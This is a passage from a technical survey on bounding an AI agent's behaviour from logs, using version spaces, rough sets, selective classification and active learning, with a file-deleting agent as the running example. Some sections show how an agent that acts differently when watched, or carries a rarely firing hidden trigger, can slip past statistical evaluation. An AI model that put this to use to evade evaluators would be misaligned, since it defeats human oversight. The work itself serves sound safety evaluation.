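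The two methods use the word "certain" differently. In a version space, a state is certain when every rule that could still be true gives the same prediction for it, including for runs that nobody has seen. In a rough set built from a log, a granule is certain when it contains no recorded exception. This second sense describes only the log, and how many runs without an exception are enough to justify a prediction is a statistical question.

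Rough sets recover better from this pair of tests. With all four features recorded, no conjunction fits both results, so the version space is empty. The rough set ends with four states in the lower approximation and eight in the upper, and the true set lies between them. But an evaluator who stopped after the first test would have cleared two states in which the agent deletes.

The advantage of extra features also weakens once the log is incomplete. If the logger adds the exact time and the file's full name, every run gets a granule to itself. There can be no conflicts, the boundary region is empty and accuracy is 1, yet the log has nothing to offer about the next run, which will fall in a granule of its own. Coarse features put different behaviours in one granule, and fine features leave most granules without any runs. Of the 16 granules that four features produce, the original three-entry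 log reaches three. (Features need not be chosen by hand, since a learner can also group states by the effects it has observed in them.)

### Extending the bounds to unseen states

Pawlak's definitions assume a universe whose members are all known, and they can give contradictory answers when applied directly to a granule with no recorded runs. Pawlak and Skowron measure how far a granule lies inside a behaviour set by the share of the granule's members that belong to the set, and by convention they give an empty granule the value 1. This does no harm in a known universe, because every object belongs to its own granule and none is empty. In software that evaluates new states against a log, the same convention would make both deletion and non-deletion certain in a granule that nobody has tested.

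To say anything about new objects, the bounds need what Pawlak and Skowron call an inductive extension. It proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Describe each recorded object by its feature values. These full descriptions are usually too specific to match many new objects.
2. Look for shorter patterns, for instance by dropping some of the features, and keep those that do well on a measure such as how many recorded examples support them.
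3. Estimate from the sample what share of the objects matching each pattern show the behaviour.
4. For a new object, collect the patterns it matches, and settle disagreements between them with a rule such as a vote. The result is an estimated degree of membership. A degree of 1 puts the object in the lower approximation, and any degree above 0 puts it in the upper.

The main assumption, made in the third step, is that the share found in the sample also holds for objects outside it. The choice of patterns and the voting rule add further assumptions. Together, these assumptions play the same role as the hypothesis class in a version space, but they are harder to see because nobody has written them down as a list of permitted rules.

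With single features as patterns, the three original entries (deletions at 1110 and 1101, none at 0110) give "requested" a share of 1, because both runs with a request ended in deletion. "Not in a temporary folder" and "unattended" also get a share of 1, based on one run each. State 1001 matches all three patterns, and its remaining feature, the missing backup, appears in none of the entries. Every pattern with evidence therefore has a share of 1, so the state enters the lower approximation. But under the rule "R and (B or not N)", the agent leaves the file alone in that state. Version spaces over conjunctions kept 1001 in the gap after the same three entries.

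At 0111 the patterns have conflicting shares. "Unattended" has a share of 1 and "not requested" a share of 0, again with one run each, while "backup" has 2/3 and "temporary folder" 1/2. A majority vote favours deletion, with two patterns for it, one against and one tied. Averaging the four shares gives about 0.54, which puts the state in the gap. The outcome therefore depends on how the designer combines the patterns.

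Skowron and Swiniarski (2005), in *Rough Sets and Higher Order Vagueness*, work through a conflict of this kind. Their table has six objects, and short rules extracted from it include "if *a* is 0, the decision is 0" and "if *c* is 0, the decision is 1". Both rules fit the table because it contains no object with *a* and *c* both 0, but a new object with those values would trigger both. Their method lists every way of removing such conflicts by adding conditions to one rule or the other. Narrowing the first rule gives the new object decision 1, while narrowing the second gives it decision 0. Both solutions fit all six objects, and either may be good enough for classification. An evaluator who wants bounds would do better to leave the conflict in place and put the new object in the gap between the lower and upper bounds.

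Skowron and Swiniarski describe extended approximations as temporary and expect them to change as new arguments for and against appear. They recommend that a classifier express the risk in its predictions rather than give only exact decisions. They also note that the concept can drift over time. For an AI agent, this happens whenever the developer updates the model, because the old log then describes a different agent.

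Experts can supply part of what the sample lacks. In the same paper, Skowron and Swiniarski let experts state dependencies between concepts. These can refer directly to the two bounds, as in "if one thing is certain and another cannot be excluded, then a third is certain." Their example concerns a slippery road and a fast car. An evaluator could write a similar constraint for an agent, such as "it can never delete a file without write access to it." This can rule out deletion in untested states, but the constraint needs evidence other than the log, such as an inspection of how the operating system enforces permissions.

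### Allowing a few exceptions per granule

In Pawlak's model, one exception among a thousand runs moves a granule into the boundary region. Ziarko's *Variable precision rough set model* (1993) relaxes this for data in which classifications are uncertain or imprecise. In Pawlak and Skowron's formulation, the user picks a tolerance *t*, a fraction between 0 and 0.5. A granule joins the lower approximation if at least 1 − *t* of its members show the behaviour, and falls outside the upper approximation if at most *t* of them do. Decision-theoretic versions derive the thresholds from how serious each possible mistake is.

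A thesis chapter, *Variable Precision Rough Sets*, notes that Ziarko's parameter β is an error rate between 0 and 0.5, while later authors use β for the share classified correctly, between 0.5 and 1. A β of 0.05 under the first convention and 0.95 under the second describe the same model, so readers should check which convention a paper uses.

The tolerance is suitable when exceptions come from occasional sensor misreadings, but dangerous when they come from a feature that nobody recorded. Suppose the log has 100 runs with a request and no backup. The agent deleted the file in the four runs where someone was watching and left it alone in the other 96, which were unattended overnight jobs. With a tolerance of 0.05, the granule falls outside the upper approximation, so deletion counts as ruled out. If the operator then moves the agent to daytime work, where someone is always watching, the deletion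 rate in that granule rises from 4% to 100% without any change in the agent, because the 4% depended on how many of the test runs were watched.

Tolerance also breaks the guarantee about extra features, even though the abstract of Ziarko's paper says the model inherits all the basic mathematical properties of Pawlak's. If the logger in the example starts to record N, the granule splits into 96 unattended runs without a deletion and four attended runs that all ended in a deletion. The attended part now enters the upper approximation, which therefore grows. This is an improvement, since the earlier bound was false, but an evaluator can no longer assume that a state once ruled out will stay ruled out when the record gets more detailed.

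An evaluator can use different tolerances for the lower and upper approximations. For a harmful behaviour, one recorded instance can be enough to keep a granule in the upper approximation, while the lower approximation tolerates some exceptions. Deletion would then be expected in a granule with 19 deletions in 20 runs, and still be considered possible in a granule with one deletion in 20. This handles an agent that acts at random more sensibly than the noise-tolerant version spaces did, because the upper approximation still includes granules where deletion is rare.

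### Rough version spaces

A version space can cover untested states, but a single contradiction in the log empties it because no rule can then fit every observation. A rough set can handle contradictions, but without an inductive extension it describes only the logged states. *Concept Learning with Approximation* (Dubois and Quafafou, 2002) combines the two in rough version spaces, which require rules to meet a weaker condition, rough consistency, instead of fitting every observation. Learning can then continue when the data are noisy or contradictory.

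The file agent shows how such a combination can work. It borrows the distinction, standard in rough set data mining, between certain rules learned from a lower approximation and possible rules learned from an upper one. Take the three original entries plus the tests at 1010 (deletes) and 1011 (doesn't), with only R and B recorded. The granule with a request and no backup now contains a contradiction. The learner relabels the data in two ways and runs candidate elimination on each version:

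| How to treat the contradictory granule | Conjunctions over R and B that fit | States accepted |
|---|---|---|
| As a non-deletion | R and B | 4 |
| As a deletion | R | 8 |

Each version of the data contains no contradictions, so neither run ends with an empty version space. The first run gives a rule for when deletion is certain, and the second gives a rule for when it is possible. The agent's true set of six states lies between them. Ordinary candidate elimination on all four features had no rule left after the same five observations.

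The result still depends on both sets of assumptions. The log contains no runs with neither a request nor a backup, so deletion is ruled out there only because the learner is restricted to conjunctions. Deletion counts as certain when there is both a request and a backup because both recorded runs of that kind ended in deletion, but the granule contains four states and the log can't show which of them the agent has visited.

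A false record does less damage than before if it contradicts another entry. Suppose the logger misses a deletion at 1100. The granule with a request and a backup becomes contradictory too, so deletion is no longer certain in any state and the lower approximation is empty. "R" is still the only possible rule, so the evaluator hasn't cleared any state in which the agent deletes, which would be the worse error for a harmful behaviour.

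The method accepts the false record if it is the only entry in its granule, because no other entry contradicts it. The method also misses an omitted feature that never varied during testing. If somebody was watching in every run, a log without N contains no contradictions that N would explain, so the granules look consistent until the agent works alone.

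## How fast the gap closes

The number of observations an evaluator needs depends on which bound has to be tight. With 20 yes/no features and a conjunctive rule, about 2,500 random observations bring the lower approximation of a harmful set close to the true set. After the same observations, the upper approximation, which is the bound that matters for a harmful behaviour, can still contain nearly all of the roughly one million possible states.

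### Surviving rules soon become accurate

Suppose the evaluator logs the agent in *m* cases, picked independently and at random from its ordinary work. The class *H* is finite and contains the true rule, and the log has no errors. Call a rule bad if it would be wrong in more than a share ε of cases, where a state that comes up often counts for more than a rare one. Four steps give the number of observations that eliminates every bad rule:

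1. A bad rule agrees with one random observation with probability at most 1 − ε.
2. It agrees with all *m* of them with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm).
3. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them survives is at most |H| · e^(−εm).
4. That probability is at most δ when *m* ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With that many observations, every surviving rule errs in at most a share ε of cases, with probability at least 1 − δ. David Haussler published this bound in 1988, and El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, compare it with what it costs never to be wrong. (Similar counting arguments bound the number of trials a planning agent needs to learn what its actions do.)

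The number of observations needed depends on the number of rules only through its logarithm, so it stays manageable even for a very large class. Over 20 features there are 3²⁰ + 1 conjunctions, about 3.5 billion, and 2,497 observations are enough for an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence. With 40 features, 4,694 are enough.

For conjunctions, this result also covers the lower approximation, because the single rule on the specific boundary accepts exactly the states in that approximation. After 2,497 observations, the rule errs in at most 1% of cases, always by leaving a deletion off the evaluator's list of certain deletions.

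*Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (Hanneke, 2015) extends this to every intersection-closed class. In such a class, for any two rules, some rule accepts exactly the states that both accept, as "R and B" does for "R" and "B". For these classes, the share of cases that the lower approximation misses shrinks in proportion to (*d* + ln(1/δ))/*m*. Here *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of states that the class can label in every possible way. For conjunctions over 20 features, *d* is 20. No learning method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor for every rule in the class and every mix of cases.

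The proof relies on the lower approximation never losing a state, so the part it misses can only shrink. Hanneke splits the log in half. The first half leaves some region missing, and observations from the second half that land there act as a fresh sample of that region and shrink it further. But the constants are large. One of the theorems needs about 143,000 observations for the guarantee that Haussler's bound gives with 2,497, so the older bound is more useful at this size.

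### The upper approximation can stay almost full

Suppose the agent never deletes without asking, so every entry in the log is a non-deletion. For any state the evaluator hasn't tested, some conjunction of all 20 features accepts only that state. This rule agrees with the whole log, so the state stays in the upper approximation.

Twenty features give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states. If all states are equally common, 2,500 observations cover at most 2,500 of them, and more than 99.7% remain in the upper approximation. The lower approximation is empty, which is already exactly right. Haussler's bound still holds, since a rule that accepts only one untested state is wrong in about one case in a million. But there is one such rule for each untested state, about a million in all, so together they accept every untested state. The evaluator would need about 4.8 million random observations to reduce the gap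 to 1% of states.

This is a problem for safety work, because an agent that never does harm is the hardest to clear. A single recorded deletion would help a great deal. Suppose instead that the agent deletes in exactly one state and the evaluator has found it. Every surviving rule must accept that state, so a rule that also accepts a distant state must ignore every feature on which the two differ. It therefore accepts every state that shares the features the two have in common, and one non-deletion among those states eliminates it. After the same 2,500 random non-deletions, the upper approximation contains a little under a quarter of the states on average.

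The evaluator can also limit how many conditions a rule may combine. A conjunction with two conditions accepts a quarter of all states, so random testing soon finds a state in which it is wrong. For an agent that never deletes, with all 2²⁰ states equally common, these are the numbers of random observations that clear every state with 95% confidence:

| Most conditions a rule may combine | Observations needed |
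|---|---|
| 2 | 34 |
| 5 | about 510 |
| 10 | about 22,600 |
| 20 | about 17.7 million |

The last row needs so many runs because the agent may follow a rule that fires very rarely, such as one with a hidden trigger. An evaluator who uses the first row gets a quick answer by assuming that no such trigger exists, and 34 clean runs are no evidence for that assumption.

### What the size of the gap depends on

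Small errors in each rule do not add up to a large gap if the rules all err in the same places. Steve Hanneke's disagreement coefficient measures how far the errors spread. Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2014), in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, define it as follows:

- Take every rule that differs from the true rule in at most a share *r* of cases.
- Find the share of cases in which at least one of these rules differs from the true one.
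- Divide that share by *r*.
- The coefficient θ is the largest value this ratio takes for any *r* above a chosen minimum (or 1, if the ratio is always smaller).

If every surviving rule is wrong in at most a fraction ε of cases, the gap is at most θ · ε. Consider an agent that deletes files older than some age limit. Rules that differ from the true one in 1% of cases set the limit slightly too high or too low, so together they cover 1% of cases on either side of the true limit. The ratio θ is therefore 2, and the gap is at most twice the error. For the agent that never deletes, the conjunctions that are wrong in at most 1% of cases together accept every state. Here θ is 100, so the bound is 100% and doesn't help the evaluator narrow the gap.

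The coefficient depends on the mix of cases as well as the class. Linear rules compare a weighted sum of the features with a fixed cutoff. Wiener and colleagues report that if the cutoff is zero, the cases are spread evenly over a sphere in *k* dimensions, and the minimum *r* is small, the coefficient for these rules is within a factor of four of π√*k*. For 20 dimensions, π√*k* is about 14, which is manageable. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) derives an upper bound on the coefficient for decision trees. A tree can express "R and (B or not N)", the rule that conjunctions could not, so a usable bound for trees would let an evaluator work with a more realistic class.

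An evaluator who doesn't know the mix of cases can use the star number, *s*, instead. It is the size of the largest set of states for which the class contains a central rule and, for each state in the set, another rule that differs from the central rule on that state and on no other state in the set. Age limits have a star number of 2. Conjunctions over 20 features have a star number of 1,048,576, where the central rule is "never" and each of the other rules applies in exactly one state. Hanneke proves that the gap shrinks at least as fast as a constant times (*s* + ln(1/δ))/*m*. For the conjunctions, this rate has 1,048,576 where the rate for the lower approximation has 20.

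Both measures can be too pessimistic for a particular log. Wiener and colleagues therefore look at the smallest set of log entries that gives the same version space as the full log. In the file agent's original log, all three entries are necessary. If the evaluator recorded 200 more random runs and none fell in the gap, the version space would still depend on only those three entries, which would be evidence that cases in the gap are rare. For the agent that never deletes, every newly visited state adds a necessary entry.

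### Answering only where all surviving rules agree

El-Yaniv and Wiener study a classifier that answers when all surviving rules agree and abstains in the gap, where they disagree. If the class contains the true rule, the classifier's answers are never wrong, which El-Yaniv and Wiener call perfect learning. They prove that no other method can guarantee zero errors for every rule in the class and every mix of cases while having higher coverage, the share of cases it answers. The more common approach, abstaining when a confidence score falls below a threshold, does not generally give the same classifier.

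For a finite class, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the coverage is at least

1 − (1/*m*)((ln 2) · min(|H|, |S|) + ln(1/δ)),

where |S| is the number of states. The proof resembles Haussler's, but the thing to eliminate is now a whole set of rules that disagree too widely. There can be up to 2 to the power |H| such sets, so taking the logarithm leaves |H| itself where Haussler has ln|H|. If there are fewer states than rules, the number of states takes its place.

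For conjunctions over 20 features, guaranteeing 99% coverage requires about 72.7 million observations. Haussler's bound requires the same number if the evaluator doesn't restrict the rules. So in the worst case, the assumption that the rule is a conjunction makes it easy to find one accurate rule, but doesn't reduce the number of observations needed for this guarantee on the gap.

A better proof could not improve the guarantee much. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a class in which each rule accepts exactly one state, and a mix of states in which the agent spends nearly all its time in one routine state that no rule accepts. It splits the remaining time among the other states, and there is a fair chance that the log includes no more than half of them. Each non-deletion eliminates at most one rule. With about a million such rules, an evaluator needs at least 13 million observations to guarantee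 99% coverage with 95% confidence. Many agents have a similar mix of work, with a few routine situations and many rare ones.

With infinitely many rules, the guarantee can disappear entirely. El-Yaniv and Wiener place the cases on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and the true rule is a straight line between them. All lines consistent with the observations agree inside a polygon whose corners are observed points on an arc. Because the arc is curved, it touches the polygon only at those corners, so a new case on the arc almost surely falls outside. Coverage is zero after any finite number of observations, even though all the remaining lines are soon highly accurate.

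Less contrived mixes give better results. If the cases come from a fixed number of bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters in *d* dimensions, the gap for linear rules shrinks at least as fast as (log *m*) to the power *d*², divided by *m*. In the long run this is almost as good as 1/*m*. But it is no use to an evaluator with ten features, because the power is then 100 and, even ignoring the constants, the expression only drops below one at around 10²⁸¹ observations.

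An evaluator can measure the gap directly instead of relying on worst-case formulas. To test whether a state is in the gap, the evaluator adds an entry for it to the log and checks whether some rule still fits, as in Hirsh's method. This check requires no new runs of the agent, and El-Yaniv and Wiener show that it is fast for linear rules. The evaluator can then draw states from the expected work and count how many are in the gap. If 300 independent draws all fall outside it, the gap makes up less than about 1% of that work, with 95% confidence.

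An evaluator who finds the coverage too low could accept some risk to get more answers. El-Yaniv and Wiener analyse a strategy that follows one surviving rule and answers in a fixed share of the gap, chosen at random. Suppose the surviving rule errs in 1% of all cases and the gap contains 40% of them. Answering in half of the gap raises coverage from 60% to 80%, and 0.6% of the answers are wrong. However, all the errors are in the gap, where 2.5% of the answers are wrong. For a harmful behaviour, the evaluator should look at the 2.5% figure, since the 0.6% average includes the 60% of cases where there was nothing to decide.

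All these results assume that the class contains the true rule. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, drop that assumption. Their method aims to match the best rule in the class and abstains in a region whose size again depends on the disagreement coefficient. For the agent that follows "R and (B or not N)", every conjunction is wrong in at least two of the sixteen states, so a method that matches the best conjunction can still clear states where the agent deletes.

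### Reliable learning and its limits

Computer scientists have arrived at the same idea several times. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) treats perfect selective classification, "confident learning" and "reliable and probably useful learning" as names for one framework. The third term goes back to *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (1988), where Rivest and Sloan call a learner reliable if it produces a program that is never wrong when it answers "yes" or "no". A program that always answers "I don't know" would meet that condition, so they also require the learner to be useful, meaning that with high probability its program rarely gives that answer.

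Their own positive result depends on a helpful teacher. The teacher breaks a complicated rule into small steps, each combining two earlier results with "and" or "or", and teaches them one at a time. For each step, the learner keeps every candidate that fits the examples. When it moves on, it uses only examples on which all the candidates for the earlier steps agree, so it never builds on a doubtful intermediate result. This works because each step has a manageable number of candidates. To copy this method, an evaluator would have to observe the agent's intermediate judgements, such as whether it regards a folder as temporary, separately from its actions.

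Kivinen (1992) proves in *Problems in Computational Learning Theory* that reliable learning without such a teacher can be infeasible even for very simple classes. For example, consider conjunctions that may require features to be present but never require them to be absent. The number of examples needed to learn these reliably grows faster than any polynomial in the number of features.

Suppose states are described by 20 features, and an agent deletes only when all 20 are present. The evaluator has seen it do so, and every other run comes from one of the 184,756 states with exactly ten features present. For each of these states, a rule that requires only its ten features would permit deletion there and in none of the others. A run without deletion therefore rules out deletion only in the state tested. The number of states with half the features present roughly doubles with each added feature.

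Kivinen's other example is rectangles, for which no finite number of examples is enough. A file agent's rule would be a rectangle if it deleted files whose size and age both fell within certain ranges. Suppose none of the tested files is in those ranges. The evaluator can draw a rectangle around any untested file that is small enough to exclude every tested one, so the evaluator can never rule out that the agent would delete an untested file. Kivinen also shows that reliable learning still needs many examples when they come from a uniform distribution, so an unlucky mix of cases is only part of the problem.

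*The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) notes that even relaxed versions of the problem can need exponentially many examples. One way around this is to ask richer questions, such as which of two cases lies further from the boundary between "yes" and "no". *Bounded Memory Active Learning through Enriched Queries* (2021) says that earlier algorithms of this kind improved results substantially but need an infeasible amount of storage to reach high accuracy. An evaluator would also need trustworthy answers to the richer questions. Watching a file agent shows whether it deletes each of two files, but doesn't directly show which deletion was closer to the boundary.

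### Choosing the tests

So far the observations have come at random from the agent's work. An evaluator with a sandbox can pick the states to test, and for some classes this makes an enormous difference. Suppose the agent deletes temporary files older than an unknown limit, somewhere between 0 and 1,024 days, and the ages of the files it meets are spread evenly over that range. The evaluator first tests a file that is 512 days old. If the agent deletes it, the limit is lower, and otherwise it is higher. Each further test in the middle of the remaining range halves the gap:

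| Tests | Remaining gap | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 days | 50% |
| 4 | 64 days | 6.3% |
| 7 | 8 days | 0.8% |
| 10 | 1 day | 0.1% |

With random observations, the gap is the distance between the oldest surviving file and the youngest deleted one. Getting the gap below 1% of cases with 95% confidence takes about 470 random observations, compared with seven chosen tests.

Halving works because a test in the middle of the range splits the surviving rules evenly. For the agent that never deletes, no test splits the single-state rules evenly, because a non-deletion in any state eliminates only one of them. To clear all the states, the evaluator has to test each one. Choosing the tests improves on random observation only by avoiding repeats.

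Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, show that when the observations contain little noise, the star number largely determines which of these situations an evaluator is in. They measure success by the error of one final rule, which is a less demanding goal than closing the gap. Even for this goal, they recall Sanjoy Dasgupta's finding that without noise, chosen tests are essentially no better than random ones in the worst case for most interesting classes. With a lot of noise, classes with the same VC dimension need roughly the same number of tests whatever their star number. Their method repeats tests to average out the noise, but avoids repeating too many in states where the outcome is close to a coin toss. Evaluators face the same choice about where to repeat tests when an agent acts differently from run to run.

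David Cohn, Les Atlas and Richard Ladner published a simpler method in 1994. It takes states in the order they come up and tests only those where the surviving rules disagree. If the class contains the true rule, skipping the other states loses no information, because the surviving rules all predict those results correctly. Wiener and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, the number of tests is close to the size of the smallest set of entries that would give the same version space.

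The method never checks states that the bounds mark as settled, so an evaluator who relies on it can't detect a false convergence like the earlier one on "R and B". Evaluators should use part of the saving to check some of those states.

### How many runs each granule needs

Classical rough set theory gives no sampling rate, but an elementary calculation supplies one for each granule.

If the agent shows the harmful behaviour in a share *p* of its runs in some granule, the probability of *n* independent runs without an instance is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The evaluator can reject, with 95% confidence, any *p* that makes this probability less than 5%. Because ln 0.05 is about −3, this rules out values of *p* above about 3/*n*. After 300 clean runs, the upper limit on *p* in that granule is therefore about 1%. One harmful run among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

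With many granules, a few will look clean by luck. To be 95% confident about 100 granules at once, the evaluator can allow each a 0.05% chance of looking clean by luck. The requirement becomes (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.0005, and since ln 2,000 is about 7.6, a limit of 1% takes about 760 clean runs per granule, or 76,000 in total. With 10,000 granules, each needs about 1,220 runs, or 12.2 million in total. Because the number per granule rises slowly, the total grows slightly faster than the number of granules, so every feature added to the record roughly doubles the number of runs needed.

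These totals assume that the evaluator can run the agent in any granule on demand. If the runs come from ordinary use, the rarest granule determines how many are needed. If that granule accounts for one run in a thousand, it takes around 760,000 runs to get the required 760 in it.

A limit on the failure rate is also weaker than the certainty that version spaces offer, because no number of clean runs brings the limit to zero. If an agent enters the granule 10,000 times a day, a limit of 1% still allows up to 100 unrequested deletions daily. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs for a single granule.

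### Dependent runs and changed work

Every figure for random observations in this section assumes the runs are independent. Agent logs often violate this, because many runs come from the same user, the same folder or one long session. Suppose 760 clean runs come from ten users, and each user's setup completely determines what the agent does. The evaluator then has only ten independent observations, and the 95% limit on the share of users whose setup leads to a deletion is about 26%. Treating the 760 runs as independent would have given 0.4% for one granule.

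The figures also assume that the agent's later work resembles the work in the log. In the earlier example, moving the agent from overnight jobs to watched daytime work raised the deletion rate in one granule from 4% to 100%. A surviving rule's error can similarly jump from 1% to 100% if the rule is wrong in every watched run and nowhere else. Standard conformal prediction, which attaches error rates to sets of possible answers, also requires new cases to be interchangeable with the old ones.

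If all surviving rules agree on an answer in a state, and the class contains the true rule, the answer is correct however often the state comes up. A change in the agent's work can therefore reduce coverage, even to zero, but it can't make the answers wrong. The evaluator will also notice a large drop in coverage, because the system will refer far more cases for review. This is a strong reason to prefer agreement to a low average error when the agent's future work is uncertain, though agreement gives no protection if the class omits the true rule.

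Recent work on abstention leaves much of this dependence in place. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (2026) applies the agreement rule to neural networks. It considers rules whose scores can change only slowly as cases move apart in the network's internal representation, so each labelled case can determine the answer for others close to it. That would help with the agent that never deletes, because one test without a deletion could rule out deletion in nearby cases too. However, the paper defines coverage and error on a fixed pool of cases, and its certificates hold only for the current representation. If a model update changed an agent's representation, the bounds would have to be recomputed even if the agent's work stayed the same.

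*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) compares classifiers that answer only when a confidence score is high enough with an ideal that answers the same share of cases but chooses them perfectly. The shortfall is at most the sum of three terms: randomness in the outcomes, the model's error in estimating them, and mistakes in ranking cases by how likely the model is to be right. Each term is an average over a population of cases, so the shortfall measured on the test population may differ on another. The ranking term is especially worrying for agents because a model can assign high confidence to wrong answers in unfamiliar states, and the classifier would then answer where it should abstain.

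The table gives the main rates and the number of observations needed for a limit of 1% at 95% confidence. The first three rows use conjunctions over 20 features as the example.

| What shrinks | Rate | Observations for 1% | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of every surviving rule | (ln(number of rules) + ln(1/δ))/*m* | 2,497 | Finite class containing the true rule; accurate, independent observations; same mix of cases later |
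| Cases the lower approximation misses | Proportional to (*d* + ln(1/δ))/*m* | 2,497, by Haussler's bound | As above, and an intersection-closed class |
| Gap, finite class | ((ln 2) · (number of rules or states, whichever is smaller) + ln(1/δ))/*m* | 72.7 million | As in the first row |
| Gap, star number *s* | Proportional to (*s* + ln(1/δ))/*m* | Depends on *s* and the constant | As in the first row, but the class may be infinite |
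| Gap, linear rules, any mix of cases | No guarantee | No number is enough | As in the first row, but with infinitely many rules |
| Gap, age limit, random observations | About 4.7/*m* | About 470 | The rule is an age limit; accurate, independent observations; same mix of cases later |
| Gap, age limit, chosen tests | 1/2ᵐ | 7 | The rule is an age limit; accurate results; any age can be tested; ages evenly spread |
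| Failure rate in one granule | About 3/*n* | About 300 | Clean, independent runs; same mix of states within the granule later |
| Failure rates in 100 granules at once | About 7.6/*n* | About 760 per granule | As above, in every granule |

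## What behaviour alone cannot settle

The rates so far describe gaps that close once an evaluator has enough observations of the right kind. Two recent proofs describe agents for which ordinary observations never close the gap, or for which "enough" may be more than anyone collects. An evaluator can remain unsure about an agent for three different reasons:

| Cause | Example with the file agent | What would help |
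|---|---|---|
| Missing observations | Nobody has seen the agent at 1000 | A test at 1000 |
| Missing features | The log omits N, so one recorded state shows both a deletion and a non-deletion | Recording N |
| A class without the true rule | The agent follows "R and (B or not N)", but the evaluator considers only conjunctions | A larger class, and tests in states that looked settled |

The last cause, that the evaluator's class does not contain the agent, is the hardest to notice, as in the false convergence on "R and B". Both proofs assume that the class does contain the agent, and a gap remains even then.

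### Predicting choices in a changed environment

Bellot and colleagues give the evaluator more data than any real one has. The evaluator knows exactly how often each outcome follows each decision in the agent's training environment. They make three further assumptions:

- The agent has an internal causal model, which describes what affects what, and picks the decision with the highest expected utility in that model.
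- The model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment. Bellot and colleagues call this grounding.
- The evaluator can see the utility that the agent maximizes, a number between 0 and 1.

Changing the environment to fix a variable at one value is different from observing the variable at that value. Suppose the files the file agent has seen without a backup mostly lacked one because their owners thought them worthless. If a fault then disables all backups, the files without one will include valuable ones. The old log doesn't show what deleting those would lead to, so we can't tell from it what the agent's model predicts for them either.

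The preference gap between two decisions is the expected utility of the first minus that of the second, in the agent's model, after the change. Many models fit the training data, so the evaluator gets a range of values for the gap. The agent is weakly predictable if the evaluator can rule out at least one decision because some alternative has higher expected utility in every model that fits. It is strongly predictable if the evaluator can rule out all decisions but one, in which case the new situation belongs to the lower approximation for the remaining decision.

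Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. A blood-pressure marker stands at 1 in 40% of patients. Among these, treatment 0 cures half and treatment 1 cures everyone. Now a second drug sets the marker to 1 in all patients. Treatment 1 looks like the obvious choice, but nobody has seen the other 60% of patients with the marker at 1, and they might respond differently. As percentages of all patients:

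| Patients | Cured by treatment 0 | Cured by treatment 1 | Lead of treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 40% already seen at 1 | 20 | 40 | +20 |
| The other 60%, worst case for treatment 1 | 60 | 0 | −60 |
| The other 60%, best case for treatment 1 | 0 | 60 | +60 |

The preference gap for treatment 1 over treatment 0 therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.8. The gap for treatment 0 over treatment 1 has a minimum of −0.8. Both minima are negative, so the evaluator can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues give two complete models that produce identical training data. In one model, treatment 1 cures 80% after the change and treatment 0 cures 20%, while in the other, treatment 1 cures 40% and treatment 0 cures 80%.

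Their first theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision. For the average patient, and if the treatment doesn't affect the marker, the evaluator can rule out treatment 0 when

share seen at 1 and cured by treatment 1 > share seen at 1 and cured by treatment 0 + share not seen at 1.

Here that would require 0.4 > 0.2 + 0.6. The left side can't exceed the share of patients seen at 1, so the evaluator can never rule anything out if that share is half or less. With the same cure rates among those patients, the share would have to exceed two thirds. When the condition fails, no other analysis of the same data would help, because opposite decisions are best under two models that both fit the data.

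Narrower questions are harder to settle. Suppose 90% of patients have the marker at 1. A treatment then needs a lead of just over 11 percentage points among them to rule out its rival on average across all patients. Now suppose the question is only about patients who report dizziness, and 10% of all patients report it and have the marker at 1. The drug might make the unseen 10% dizzy too, so half of the dizzy patients could be ones nobody has seen with the marker at 1, and no lead among the other half would be large enough to rule out the rival.

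This gap comes from missing observations, which more logging in the training environment can't supply. It also comes partly from a missing feature, a hidden variable with five values that differs between patients. Recording this variable would not be enough to close the gap because, for three of its values, patients never have the marker at 1 in training. The evaluator would only learn more precisely which observations were missing.

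The problem is worse when the agent learns that something about a variable has changed but not what. Bellot and colleagues prove that the preference gap can then be as low as −1 in either direction, whatever the training data, so the evaluator can't rule out any decision in any context.

### Fairness and harm in the agent's own model

An agent might also choose a decision that its own model represents as unfair or harmful. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair to a group if, in the agent's model, the group's members would on average have done equally well as members of another group. Nobody can observe the same person in both groups. If a decision succeeds for 70% of the group, their success rate as members of the other group could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, which puts the difference between −0.7 and 0.3. This range is 1 wide and includes 0 whatever the observed success rate, so an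 observer can never conclude that the agent's model represents the decision as unfair, or as nearly fair.

Harm is easier to bound. Bellot and colleagues define it as the expected loss compared with a default decision, which here means the share of patients whom a treatment fails but the default would have cured. Before the second drug arrives, treatment 1 cures 60% of all patients and treatment 0 cures 40%. If treatment 1 cures everyone whom treatment 0 would have cured, it harms nobody. If the two groups don't overlap, it harms 40%. (These figures follow from the paper's definition. The inequality printed in its theorem doesn't fit that definition, since it would put the harm at 1 for two treatments that always work.)

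### What narrows the range

The medical example shows how much each assumption contributes:

| What the evaluator assumes | Minimum, 1 over 0 | Minimum, 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| An unspecified change to the marker | −1 | −1 |
| The marker is at 1 in 90% of new patients | about −0.55 | −1 |
| A drug sets the marker to 1 in everyone | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The same, but the agent's probabilities may be off by 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
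| The same, but the agent pursues a related goal | −0.64 | −0.82 |

In the last row, the agent has its own measure of health, which counts a patient as healthy in at least 90% of the cases where the recorded outcome is good. This row is the closest to a case where the class does not contain the true rule. If the evaluator knows nothing about how the agent's measure relates to the recorded outcome, both minima fall to −1.

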